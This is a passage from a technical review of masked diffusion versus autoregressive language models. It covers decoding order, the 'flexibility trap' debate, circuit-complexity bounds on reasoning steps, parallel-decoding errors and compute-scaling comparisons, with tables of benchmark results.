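Kim and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm exists for a substantial share of the mask patterns in the middle range, assuming that an unproven but well-supported prediction from statistical physics is correct. More training data would not help, because the problem stays hard even when the exact process that generated the text is known. They obtained similar results for two other families of text under different assumptions.

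The hard range of masking rates is where almost the whole text is hidden. Training draws the masking rate uniformly, so for a long text the rate rarely falls in that range. But a model that fills in a blank text in random order has to pass through that range every time.

Left-to-right is the easy order here only because the colours come first. Kim and colleagues allow the hidden variables to appear anywhere, so the theorem doesn't single out left-to-right order. If the statements came first, an autoregressive model would have to keep them consistent with colours it had not yet written, and would face the same hard range.

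Kim and colleagues also found that a trained diffusion model can often avoid the hard tasks by choosing its own order. On artificial text with 25 hidden variables and 275 observations, a model that filled positions in random order predicted 78% of the observations correctly, barely better than the 75% for naive guessing. The same model reached 94% with confidence-based decoding. On Sudoku, choosing the order raised accuracy from under 7% to almost 90%. These results support the claim that training on every order makes learning harder, but not the claim that models should write from left to right.

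### The cost on ordinary text

To find out whether ordinary text behaves similarly, Kim and colleagues rearranged the tokens of every training text by one fixed permutation and trained a causal network to predict them in the new order. They replaced the usual way of representing positions, which favours left-to-right order, with one the network learns from scratch. Models trained with a random permutation reached a worse likelihood than models trained on the original order with the same compute. The gap was smaller when the permutation was closer to the original order.

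Masked diffusion did not do much worse than training on one random order, even though it has exponentially more tasks to learn. So the number of orders may matter less than how hard a typical order is. Kim and colleagues suggest that practice on one task helps with the others.

Xue and colleagues also found that a network learns ordinary left-to-right order much faster than a randomly chosen fixed order.

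A random permutation also separates words from their neighbours, though, so the model may have to predict the middle of a phrase from scattered words elsewhere in the text. These experiments show that text is easier to predict from nearby context, but not that predicting forwards is better than predicting backwards, which would also keep neighbouring words together.

The effect of order is also modest once a diffusion model has been trained. Kim and colleagues measured one model's loss as 3.171 from left to right and 3.245 in random order, a difference of about 2%. Some of the computation used in training may be avoidable too. *Stop Training for the Worst* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same authors, changes the mask patterns used in training. A model with 125 million parameters trained this way reached the same accuracy in up to 2.3 times fewer steps.

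### The Flexibility Trap

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the best-known case for generating text from left to right in *The Flexibility Trap*. They took trained diffusion models and changed only the decoding order, which removes the differences in data, size and training loss that complicate most comparisons with autoregressive models.

The experiments tested LLaDA, its successor LLaDA 1.5 and Dream on GSM8K, MATH-500 (a selection of 500 MATH problems) and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. Each answer had 256 tokens, and the models wrote one token per step, which ruled out errors from filling several positions at once. In the free-order condition, the models wrote blocks of 32 tokens from left to right and used confidence-based decoding inside each block. In the left-to-right condition, they always filled the leftmost gap.

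Ni and colleagues compared the two by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

They chose this measure because reinforcement learning can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces. The table shows their results for LLaDA as percentages, including those from a test with completely random order.

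| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, by confidence | 78.6 | 30.4 | 40.7 | 40.5 |
| One attempt, left to right | 78.0 | 27.9 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| One attempt, random order | 43.3 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| 128 attempts, by confidence | 97.0 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| 128 attempts, left to right | 99.0 | 75.6 | 78.7 | 83.0 |
| 128 attempts, random order | 97.5 | 70.6 | 71.8 | 64.9 |

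Confidence-based decoding scores higher on all four tests with a single attempt, but left-to-right decoding scores higher on all four with 128 attempts, by as much as 16 points on HumanEval. Dream and LLaDA 1.5 show the same general pattern.

On HumanEval, LLaDA solved almost no problems in free order that it didn't also solve from left to right. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 21.3% of the 164 problems (about 35) only from left to right and 0.6% (one) only in free order. Ni and colleagues, who ran this test, also varied the block length on HumanEval. The model's score with 8, 32 or 128 attempts fell as the blocks got longer and gave it more freedom over the order.

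Their explanation concerns words such as "therefore", "since" and "thus". An argument can continue in several ways at these points, so the model's uncertainty about the next token is high. A left-to-right model has to choose a word before it writes what follows, and different attempts continue differently. Confidence-based decoding tends to skip such words and write the easier text after them first. When the model returns to the gap, the later text already determines which connective fits. Ni and colleagues measured the uncertainty when the model filled in these words and found that it was much lower in free order, an effect they call entropy degradation.

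Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, helped free order, but its curve on HumanEval was still lower than that of left-to-right order when each used its best temperature.

### Training from left to right

Ni and colleagues then used left-to-right order for reinforcement learning. They used GRPO, a standard method that compares a group of answers to the same question and reinforces the above-average ones. Diffusion models normally have to estimate the answer probabilities that it needs, because in free order an answer of $N$ tokens could have been written in up to $N!$ orders. Their version, JustGRPO, makes the model write from left to right during training, with everything to the right masked. The probability of an answer $o$ to a question $q$ is then an exact product:

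$$p(o \mid q) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p_\theta(o_k \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{k-1}, \square, \dots, \square).$$

The network keeps its bidirectional attention. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.6% to 89.1%, while the best of three other methods that Ni and colleagues compared under the same settings reached 86.9%. On MATH-500, the corresponding scores were 45.1% and 41.8%.

JustGRPO samples answers in a different order and also replaces an approximate probability with an exact one. Ni and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two changes by training with one fixed random order, which also gives an exact probability. That version reached only 82.2% on GSM8K, so an exact probability is not enough. But random order is a weak control, since LLaDA often writes broken formulas in random order and has few good answers to learn from. Training with exact probabilities in a sensible free order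 would be a better test.

The tests of the trained model also used confidence-based decoding in blocks of 32. The 89.1% therefore shows that left-to-right training improves the model, but not that the model must generate text in that order afterwards.

### An objection to the trap

Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, argue that most of the loss of variety comes from a detail of the decoding rule. "Confidence-based decoding" can mean either of two procedures:

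1. In low-confidence remasking, which Ni and colleagues used, the model draws a token at random for every gap, then keeps the drawn token with the highest probability.
2. In top-probability selection, the model first picks the gap where its best guess has the highest probability, then draws a token for that gap and keeps whatever comes up.

If the model always takes its best guess, the two are identical. Once it samples at random, they behave very differently. Suppose every gap has the same 20 possible tokens, and the likeliest has a probability of 10%. Random draws should then give one of the other 19 tokens 90% of the time. But low-confidence remasking keeps such a token only if none of the gaps drew the likeliest one. With $m$ gaps, the chance is

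$$0.9^m,$$

which is about 3% for 32 gaps and 0.0001% for 128. The second procedure keeps it at 90%, however many gaps there are.

Low-confidence remasking therefore acts rather like a lower temperature. This would explain why free order does well with one attempt and badly with many. It may also explain the effect of block length, because the model has more gaps to choose from in a longer block and no choice in a block of one token.

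Jeon and colleagues found that low-confidence remasking in LLaDA mostly kept the model's first choice, even at high temperatures. When they switched to top-probability selection, LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 reached about the same pass@k as with left-to-right decoding. Top-probability selection still fills in the easy positions first and postpones the connectives, so postponing them cannot be the main cause of the gap between low-confidence remasking and left-to-right decoding.

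They then changed only the first step, so that the model began at its most uncertain position. This gave higher pass@k than left-to-right decoding. Sampling answers this way instead of left to right also improved three reinforcement learning methods, including the one from *The Flexibility Trap*.

The objection may not explain the whole gap in the table. Ni and colleagues also tried choosing positions by the entropy of the model's predictions, or by the margin between its two best guesses. As usually defined, neither rule depends on which token the model has drawn, so neither should have the filtering problem. Both scored closer to left-to-right decoding on HumanEval but still below it. Order may have a small effect of its own, but the large gap in the table is poor evidence for that effect.

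The effect of decoding order may also depend on the prompt. *LogicDiff* (2026) proposes a decoder that fills in tokens according to their logical role, and reports that it helps when the prompt contains no solved examples but is redundant and sometimes harmful when the prompt includes them. *LogicDiff* concludes that the trap mainly affects prompts without examples, because a model given solved examples already tends to follow a reasonable order.

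### Answers that come before their reasons

With longer blocks, or no blocks, a diffusion model can make a more obvious mistake by committing to the final answer before it has written the reasoning. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared unrestricted decoding over 512 positions with a rule that lets the model fill only positions within 16 places of the leftmost gap. They always used the model's best guess, so the sampling problem that Jeon and colleagues describe does not apply.

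On 1,069 GSM8K questions, the model answered 76.9% correctly with unrestricted decoding and 82.5% with the restricted rule. When the prompt told the model to think step by step, accuracy fell to 74.3% with unrestricted decoding and stayed about the same, at 83.2%, with the restricted rule. The instruction made the model more likely to settle on its answer before most of the reasoning, which happened in 24.5% of cases, up from 15.9%.

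The restriction helped most when a wrong answer had come before the reasoning. With the first prompt, it corrected 59.5% of these answers but only 16.4% of other wrong answers.

The length of the answer space also matters. On MATH-500 with 512 positions, LLaDA typically fixed its answer after 23% of the steps, and the restricted rule improved accuracy by 8.1 points. With 1,024 positions, the model seldom wrote reasoning after its answer, and the gain was only 0.4 points. Dream rarely answered early at any length but still gained 2 to 5 points, so early answers can't fully explain the gains.

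In a more direct test, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions and reserved one position for the letter of the answer. They blocked that position for roughly the first half of generation. As a control, they blocked a reasoning token that the model would have written at about the same time.

| | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 87.5% | 90.0% |
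| LLaDA 1.5 | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream | 55.8% | 69.7% |

This is the best evidence that reasons should come before conclusions, because the two conditions differ only in which position is delayed. That requirement is fairly weak, since the models could fill in the other positions in any order, and even the restricted rule left them a window of 16 positions. Reserving a position for the answer also made the models choose an answer much earlier than they normally would, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary answers.

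The results also fit Ni and colleagues' finding that free order does slightly better on a single attempt. Their models could generate tokens in any order only within blocks of 32, so they could not fill in a distant answer early.

### What diffusion models do when they can choose

If left-to-right order suits reasoning, a diffusion model that is free to choose might be expected to stay close to it. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, measured this with a score called ARness. It is the share of steps in which the model fills the leftmost remaining gap. If $p_c$ is the position filled at step $c$ and $M_{c-1}$ is the set of gaps just before it, then

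$$\text{ARness} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{c=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\big[p_c = \min M_{c-1}\big].$$

Strict left-to-right order scores 1, and a random order over 256 positions scores about 0.02. With confidence-based decoding, LLaDA scored 0.73 and Dream scored 0.92. LLaDA had to write in blocks, which raises the score somewhat, but random order within blocks of 32 positions would score only about 0.13.

Dream solved 78.2% of the problems both in its own order and strictly from left to right, as expected given that the two orders are almost the same. LLaDA's accuracy was 51.9% in its own order and 71.9% from left to right, although elsewhere Li and colleagues describe its performance in the two orders as comparable. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 collapsed in random order, as Ni and colleagues also found.

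Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, carried out a broader study of eight models on 58 benchmarks. They used separate measures for order and for speed, because a model can write several tokens per step and still move from left to right. Kendall's $\tau$ compares every pair of positions in the output:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

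$C$ is the number of pairs in which the model finished the left token first, and $D$ the number in which it finished the right one first. Left-to-right order gives 1, random order about 0, and right-to-left order −1. The parallelism score is the average number of tokens finished per step:

$$\text{AFP} = \frac{n}{T_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $T_{\text{eff}}$ counts the steps in which the model finished at least one token.

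Kendall's $\tau$ and ARness can differ a good deal. If a model writes the last of ten tokens first and the rest from left to right, ARness is 0.9 but $\tau$ is 0.6, because that token is out of order with all nine others.

Zhong and colleagues analysed generation order in LLaDA2-flash, a block diffusion model with 100 billion parameters. Within blocks, $\tau$ was above 0.8 on mathematics, reasoning and programming, so the model finished fewer than one pair in ten in reverse order. $\tau$ was lower on language understanding and agent tasks. On knowledge questions, the model tended to write the structural words of a sentence first and the details later.

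Correct answers had a higher parallelism score than wrong ones, probably because a model can safely write more tokens at once when it assigns them high probability. The exception was output in which the model looped, where the score was five to seven times the normal level and $\tau$ was close to zero. In the last block of an answer, $\tau$ fell in every subject because the model often wrote the end-of-text token first, then filled in the space before it.

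*Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) gives a reason for preferring left-to-right order. A model that writes one token at a time and cannot revise its output does best to write the token with the highest predicted probability. This is usually the next token, because it directly follows finished text. The paper describes this argument as an empirical intuition rather than a proof. It also notes that end-of-text tokens can make a model fill in an answer backwards, because one such token at the end makes another more likely just before it, and so on towards the front.

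### Does the order come from the data?

LLaDA, Dream and LLaDA2-flash all learned from text that people or autoregressive models wrote from left to right, so their preference for that order may come from the data.

The masked diffusion loss treats all orders equally, so it cannot by itself produce a preference for left-to-right order. Rearranging the positions of every training text in the same way would leave the minimum loss unchanged, and a perfect model's preferred order would be rearranged along with the text. Besides the data, the preference could come from the network, which may represent positions in a way that favours neighbours, or from training in blocks. In Dream and LLaDA2-flash, it could also come from the autoregressive weights they started from. LLaDA did not start from such weights, and it is the least left-to-right of the three on the measures available.

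Li and colleagues argue that the data are a main cause. When they fine-tuned LLaDA on long chains of thought with the usual diffusion loss, its ARness rose from 0.73 to 0.81. Dream's rose only from 0.92 to 0.93, but it had little room to rise. This fits their explanation, but they don't report a control with the same amount of fine-tuning on less ordered text.

They also measured how strongly each segment $s_n$ of a text depends on the segments before it. An autoregressive model computes how much more probable the segment becomes once those segments are visible in addition to the prompt $x$:

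$$\text{SeqDep} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\big[\log p(s_n \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{n-1}) - \log p(s_n \mid x)\big].$$

The values were high for ordinary web text and for chains of thought, and they increased as the text went on. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the data have a built-in order. But with a perfect scoring model, the average of each term is the mutual information between a segment and the earlier ones. Mutual information is symmetric, so the earlier segments are exactly as informative about the later one as it is about them. A high score therefore shows that the parts of a text depend on each other, which makes them hard to write independently, but it isn't evidence for either direction.

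Li and colleagues then changed the data, training models on about 103,000 examples, each with several independent solutions to the same problem followed by a summary, and made the models write the solutions side by side. On GSM8K, at one token per step, Dream scored 83.6%, compared with 78.0% after training on the same solutions arranged as ordinary chains of thought. It scored slightly higher, 85.1%, with ordinary confidence-based decoding. The gain therefore came from the new data, and possibly from combining several solutions, but not from making the model write them side by side. The steps within each solution were also in the usual order, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do if they came in a different order.

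An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the order of the written steps without changing how they depend on each other. Researchers would take a large set of worked solutions and make a second version with the steps reversed, so that each text starts with the answer and ends with the givens, while the words within each step stay in their normal order. They would then train masked diffusion models and autoregressive models from scratch on each version, with the same network size and compute. The diffusion models would have to train without dividing the text into blocks.

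If the diffusion model trained on reversed solutions still worked out the givens first, it would write the steps from right to left. That would mean its order follows the logic of the problem, and that left-to-right writing is useful only because people usually put premises first. If it wrote the answer before the reasons, it would be following the layout of the text, and its accuracy would show whether that order matters. The autoregressive model trained on the same reversed text would show how much accuracy is lost when a fixed order forces a model to write the answer before the reasons.

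The diffusion models should also be able to choose their order by something other than confidence, which can favour a gap just because its neighbours are already filled. Hong, Lee and Ye (2026) describe a suitable model in *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond*. It learns its writing order from scratch along with its other parameters, and they report that it outperforms other discrete diffusion models on tests of language modelling.

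Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment, but there is some evidence for the first outcome. Yeom and colleagues describe a study by Yu and colleagues (2026) that asked diffusion models to print the answer before the reasoning. On difficult questions, the answer could still settle after the reasoning. The star graph gives similar evidence from autoregressive models, since GPT-2 could solve it once it wrote the path backwards. In both cases, the better order was the order in which the problem is solved, which happens to be left to right for most written reasoning.

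## The view that the number of sequential steps decides

Steps that depend on each other have to happen one after another. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each of which works on all positions at once, using the results of the layer below. In a network with 32 layers, a chain of dependent computations can therefore run through at most 32 layers in one pass, however the network was trained. For a longer chain, the model has to write down intermediate results and run again.

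An autoregressive model makes one sequential pass for every token of a chain of thought, and a masked diffusion model makes one for every denoising step. On this view, models with enough passes can solve the same problems whatever their training objective, and the objective matters mainly because it affects how many passes a model makes and how much it writes in each.

### What one pass can do

Theorists make this precise with Boolean circuits, networks of gates that compute AND, OR and NOT. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the longest path from input to output, which is the time it needs if all gates work in parallel. Four classes of problem matter here, and each contains the ones above it:

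| Class | What it allows for inputs of length $N$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | fixed depth, gates with any number of inputs | adding two binary numbers |
| TC⁰ | the same, plus gates that check whether enough inputs are 1 | parity: is the number of ones odd? |
| NC¹ | depth proportional to $\log N$, two inputs per gate | following five cups through $N$ shuffles |
| P | any computation whose time is polynomial in $N$ | finding the output of a given circuit |

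Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a Transformer of fixed depth can solve only AC⁰ problems in a single pass if it stores each number with a fixed number of bits. With a chain of thought of $T$ tokens, it can solve any problem that has circuits of $T$ gates, by writing the value of one gate per token, always after the gates that feed into it. With only about $\log N$ tokens, it still can't solve problems outside AC⁰.

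These limits depend on the assumptions. A Transformer whose numerical precision grows with the input length can count, which takes it beyond AC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that one such idealised model, given chains of polynomial length, can solve exactly the problems in P.

Li, Liu and colleagues also trained Transformers on artificial problems. Three of these, including the composition of permutations (the cup problem) and finding a circuit's output, probably require serial work. On these three, models without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed, while models with one succeeded once the number of layers passed a small threshold. On parity, a single layer was enough even without a chain of thought.

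### Parity in both regimes

Parity is a simple example of a regular language, a set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise in one reading. For parity, one bit of memory is enough. Take the string 10110101, which has five ones. An autoregressive model can keep a running result, where 1 means odd:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
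| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each new token depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so every step is easy, but there are eight of them. A masked diffusion model can combine neighbours instead:

| Step | Pairs it combines | Tokens it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 11, 01, 01 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 10, 11 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 |

It reaches the same answer in three passes. For 1,024 bits, the running result takes 1,024 passes and the pairwise method takes 10.

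The same method works for every regular language. Each stretch of the string changes the machine's memory in one of a fixed number of ways, and a single token can record which one. The changes made by two neighbouring stretches always combine into another change from the same set. Parity has two possible changes, "keep" and "flip", and the five cups have 120 possible rearrangements.

An autoregressive model could also write the pairwise results, but only one per pass. Writing several tokens at once reduces the number of passes, regardless of the training loss. This saves time but not computation, because a bidirectional model recomputes the whole text in every pass. The 10 passes over 2,047 positions therefore require about 20,000 position updates, while an autoregressive model that stores its earlier computations needs about 2,000.

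### Diffusion steps as loops

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) extends the theory to masked diffusion by comparing it with a padded looped Transformer. A looped Transformer gets more computation time by repeatedly applying the same block of layers to its own internal state. Padding adds blank tokens to the end of the input, which give the network extra space for intermediate results.

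A masked diffusion model has the same two resources in its denoising steps and its output positions. Write $\mathrm{MDM}[T,P]$ for the problems that such a model can solve with $T$ steps and $P$ output positions, and $\mathrm{PLT}[T,P]$ for those that a looped Transformer can solve with $T$ loops and $P$ blanks. Then

$$\mathrm{MDM}[T,P] \subseteq \mathrm{PLT}[T,P] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{PLT}[T,P] \subseteq \mathrm{MDM}[T,(N+P)D],$$

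where $D$ is the length of the list of numbers that the network stores at each position. The extra factor arises because a looped model carries those numbers into the next loop, whereas a diffusion model carries over only the tokens it has written. It has to spell out the numbers in extra positions. Since $D$ grows only with $\log N$, the two kinds of model are equivalent up to a small factor in space.

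To imitate a chain of thought, a masked diffusion model can simply fill in one token at a time from left to right. It can therefore solve everything that a Transformer with a chain of thought can solve, in the same number of steps. But the proof uses a great deal of space, because bidirectional attention has to reproduce causal attention. It does this by keeping a separate copy of the text for each position, which takes

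$$T + (N+T)^2$$

output positions. For a question of 100 tokens and a chain of 400, that is about 250,000. With causal attention the squared term disappears, so this cost comes from the attention pattern and not from diffusion.

Chains of thought can imitate diffusion as well, at the price of more steps. The range of each method then depends on the number of steps, with a polynomial number of output positions for diffusion:

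| Steps | Chain of thought | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed number | at most AC⁰ | AC⁰ |
| about $\log N$ | at most AC⁰, or TC⁰ with more precise numbers | all of NC¹, including every regular language |
| polynomial in $N$ | P | P |

The two differ only in the middle row. For models with fixed precision, parity is an example because it lies outside AC⁰. For models that can count, the example has to be harder, such as the five cups, and the proof then assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. Svete and Sabharwal say that chains of thought need a number of steps proportional to $N$ on such problems, but their theorem rules out only chains of about $\log N$ steps.

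Some problems, such as linear programming and finding the output of a circuit, gain little from parallel steps. This assumes, again without proof, that some problems in P cannot be solved quickly in parallel. Svete and Sabharwal conclude that autoregressive models are more efficient for these problems because they can reuse stored computations.

### The conditions of the equivalence

The diffusion model in these theorems is more capable than LLaDA in several ways. It can overwrite tokens it has already written. An ordinary masked diffusion model has to write each new version into fresh positions, which takes up to $T$ times as much space. The theorems also assume that the model is given quotients and remainders for each position number, because a network with fixed precision can't compute them.

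Most importantly, the model has a planner that decides which positions to fill next. Confidence-based decoding can serve as the planner if the confidences are right, so a separate network isn't required. The freedom to choose an order is essential here, though Ni and colleagues, in *The Flexibility Trap*, blame it for a loss of variety. Svete and Sabharwal show that a model that fills positions in random order and predicts every hidden token perfectly can't get beyond AC⁰. The final answer may come up first in a random order, so a perfect model must be able to produce it from the question alone in one pass.

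This exposes a gap in Nie and colleagues' argument from consistency, which assumes that a large enough Transformer can reach the minimum of either loss. Reaching the minimum of the diffusion loss requires predicting the answer with all the working hidden. For problems beyond AC⁰, no such network with fixed depth can do that for inputs of every length, however many parameters it has. Next-token training on worked solutions requires predicting the answer only after the working. Masked diffusion can still solve these problems by filling in the tokens in a good order, but it spends part of its training on predictions it can't learn to make.

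### The cost of filling positions together

In the parity example, each new token follows from what is already there. When several answers are possible, filling positions in parallel can produce mismatches like "New Angeles" even if the network is perfect. Suppose the right answer is "1 2" or "2 1", with equal chance. The network correctly gives each position a probability of one half for 1 and one half for 2. If it fills both positions in the same step, it draws them independently:

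| Output | Correct probability | Both positions in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 2 2 | 0% | 25% |

Half of the outputs are wrong. With two steps, the model draws the first number, takes it as input, and then gives the other number a probability of 100%.

More steps reduce the error in general. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) bounds the difference between the model's output distribution and the true one after $T$ steps by a quantity proportional to

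$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{L} I(x_i;\, x_{\text{others}}),$$

plus a term for imperfect training. $I$ is the mutual information between token $i$ and the others. If the question fully determines the answer, the sum is zero, and a perfect network makes no error however many positions it fills at once. Parity therefore needs several steps because the computation is deep, while "1 2" or "2 1" needs them because two random choices have to agree.

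A decoder can reduce errors by filling positions together only when the model is nearly certain of each. If $k$ guesses each have a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of being right, all of them are right with probability at least $1-k\delta$, even if they depend on each other. For five guesses at 99% each, that probability is at least 95%. Fast-dLLM, a widely used method, relies on such a confidence threshold. Li, Muhtar and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points for LLaDA and 0.1 points for Dream. It also made both models write in an order closer to left to right. But *ParallelBench* (2025), a benchmark for parallel decoding, finds that current methods have trouble adjusting the number of tokens per step to the difficulty of the task.

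### Fluent text and correct text

The number of steps needed depends on the measure of success. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares two measures. Perplexity averages over tokens and reflects fluency. The sequence error rate is the probability that a generated text breaks the rules of the language anywhere.

A longer version of the number example shows how far apart the two can be. Imagine a text of 1,000 tokens made up of 500 separate pairs, each of which must be "1 2" or "2 1". The model fills it in over $T$ steps, and each position lands in a random step. The two members of a pair fall in the same step with probability $1/T$, and then clash half the time, so the whole text is correct with probability

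$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2T}\right)^{500} \approx e^{-250/T}.$$

| Steps | Correct pairs | Texts with no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 98.4% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 8% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 78% |

Almost every pair is right after 32 steps, and this would also be true of a longer text. But the number of steps has to grow in proportion to the text's length to keep the last column at the same level.

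Feng and colleagues proved results of both kinds. For an $n$-gram language, in which each token depends only on the $n-1$ tokens before it, a masked diffusion model gets close to the best possible perplexity in

$$O\!\left(\frac{n-1}{\epsilon^{n}}\right)$$

steps, where $\epsilon$ sets the permitted gap. The length of the text does not appear in the formula. The number can still be large, though. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, going from $n=2$ to $n=4$ multiplies it by 300. For the sequence error rate, they constructed a language with 16 symbols, generated by a process that moves at random between hidden states. Unless the number of steps grows at least in proportion to the length, more than half of the generated texts contain a mistake.

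The finding that masked diffusion handles regular languages in about $\log N$ steps comes from a different task, so it need not contradict this result. Svete and Sabharwal ask the model to judge a given string, where nothing is random, while Feng and colleagues ask it to generate one. Feng and colleagues' proof also has the model fill positions in random order. In the example with 500 pairs, a good planner would fill the first member of every pair in one step and the second in the next, and make no mistakes. Choosing positions by confidence alone would not produce that order, because all 1,000 positions start out equally uncertain.

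Experiments by Feng and colleagues are consistent with the theory. On artificial languages, with texts of up to 512 tokens, diffusion models needed about 64 steps to come close to the perplexity of an autoregressive model. Their sequence error rate fell much more slowly and was still higher than the autoregressive model's after 2,048 steps. On ordinary English, a small diffusion model matched the perplexity of GPT-2 Medium with 32 steps for 1,024 tokens, and generated text 2.28 times as fast. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters dropped sharply when there were fewer steps than tokens, and using more than one step per token helped only slightly.

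### Accuracy against the number of steps

Li, Muhtar and colleagues give figures for larger models. Each answer had 1,024 positions, and only the number of steps changed.

| Steps | Tokens per step | GSM8K, LLaDA | GSM8K, Dream | MATH-500, LLaDA | MATH-500, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 66.5% | 68.9% | 30.4% | 35.0% |
| 512 | 2 | 62.0% | 58.5% | 28.0% | 20.8% |
| 336 | 3 | 54.4% | 49.4% | 20.6% | 11.4% |
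| 256 | 4 | 46.4% | 35.0% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

When Dream generates four tokens per step, it loses about half of its accuracy on GSM8K and three quarters on MATH-500. LLaDA loses less, but it also loses a larger share on MATH-500, the harder test.

This is weak evidence that reasoning needs many sequential steps. A GSM8K problem takes at most eight steps of arithmetic, and even the fastest setting allows 256 passes through the whole network, so the models are very unlikely to have run out of sequential computation. They more likely committed to tokens that didn't fit together, or to results they had not yet computed.

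Training also changes how much accuracy a model loses. Li, Muhtar and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Dream on ordinary chains of thought and another on solutions arranged side by side. With 256 steps, the first scored 46.5% on GSM8K and the second scored 60.9%. The second still reached 57.4% with ordinary confidence-based decoding, so most of the difference came from the data. Forcing the original Dream to write several solutions side by side lowered its score from 35.0% to 31.0%. All these runs used the same objective and number of steps, so the number of steps alone did not decide the outcome.

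Longer chains were not always better. With the total length fixed, the version trained on side-by-side solutions scored 8 points higher when it wrote three shorter solutions and summarised them than when it wrote one long solution.

### Whether training finds these solutions

The theorems establish that suitable parameters exist, but not that any training objective leads to them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) states that it analyses expressive power, not learnability. The star graph, which GPT-2 learned to solve backwards but not forwards, shows how far what a model learns can fall short of what it can express.

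For masked diffusion, the gap is largely unexplored. Svete and Sabharwal report no experiments and note that there is little research on training such models on formal languages. They also expect the planning in their proofs to be hard to learn because it depends on remainders, and Transformers have trouble learning functions whose output can change with any small change in the input.

The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit. Combining 1,024 bits in pairs takes ten rounds, and a 32-layer network might fit all ten into a single pass. In practice, the solutions that training can find may therefore limit a network well before its depth does.

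Chains of thought and denoising steps have an advantage over looped Transformers when the training text includes the intermediate steps. A looped Transformer, as Svete and Sabharwal point out, gets a training signal only from the final answer and has to learn the intermediate steps without examples. A diffusion model trained on running parities, written out bit by bit, can learn to fill in each result from its neighbour. But that text has no examples of combining distant pairs, so there is no obvious reason the model would learn the method that takes ten passes instead of a thousand.

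## What happens when data and compute are held equal

LLaDA and LLaMA3 were trained on different text, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training objective. The most direct test is to train models of the same size on the same text with the same compute, changing only the objective. If the models reason differently, the cause must be the objective or something that changes with it, such as the attention pattern.

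Nie and colleagues came close to holding data and compute equal when they trained autoregressive and diffusion models smaller than LLaDA on LLaDA's data. The two kinds of model performed about equally well. At 1 billion parameters, they had the same architecture, data and training settings, but the larger pairs differed slightly in size.

This does not contradict the 16-fold compute gap reported in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024), the earlier study by several of the same researchers, because that gap was measured by loss, not test scores.

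### How to measure a compute multiple

Researchers count training compute in FLOPs, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer carries out. A budget of $10^{20}$ FLOPs can pay for a large network trained on little text or a small network trained on a lot, and a poor choice would make any objective look bad. At each budget they therefore train networks of several sizes, fit a curve to the losses and take its lowest point as the best loss $L^*$ for that budget. Over a range of budgets $C$, this best loss follows a power law fairly closely:

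$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

In symbols, the compute multiple at a loss $L$ is

$$c = \frac{C_{\text{diffusion}}(L)}{C_{\text{autoregressive}}(L)}.$$

Wang and colleagues fitted the loss per token as $L = aC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute in FLOPs. They found $a = 40.95$ and $\alpha = 0.0618$ for autoregressive models, and $a = 57.87$ and $\alpha = 0.0659$ for ordinary masked diffusion. At $10^{20}$ FLOPs, the formula gives losses of 2.38 for autoregressive models and 2.78 for masked diffusion. It predicts that an autoregressive model would reach 2.78 with about $7.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, so masked diffusion needs about 12.8 times as much compute to reach that loss.

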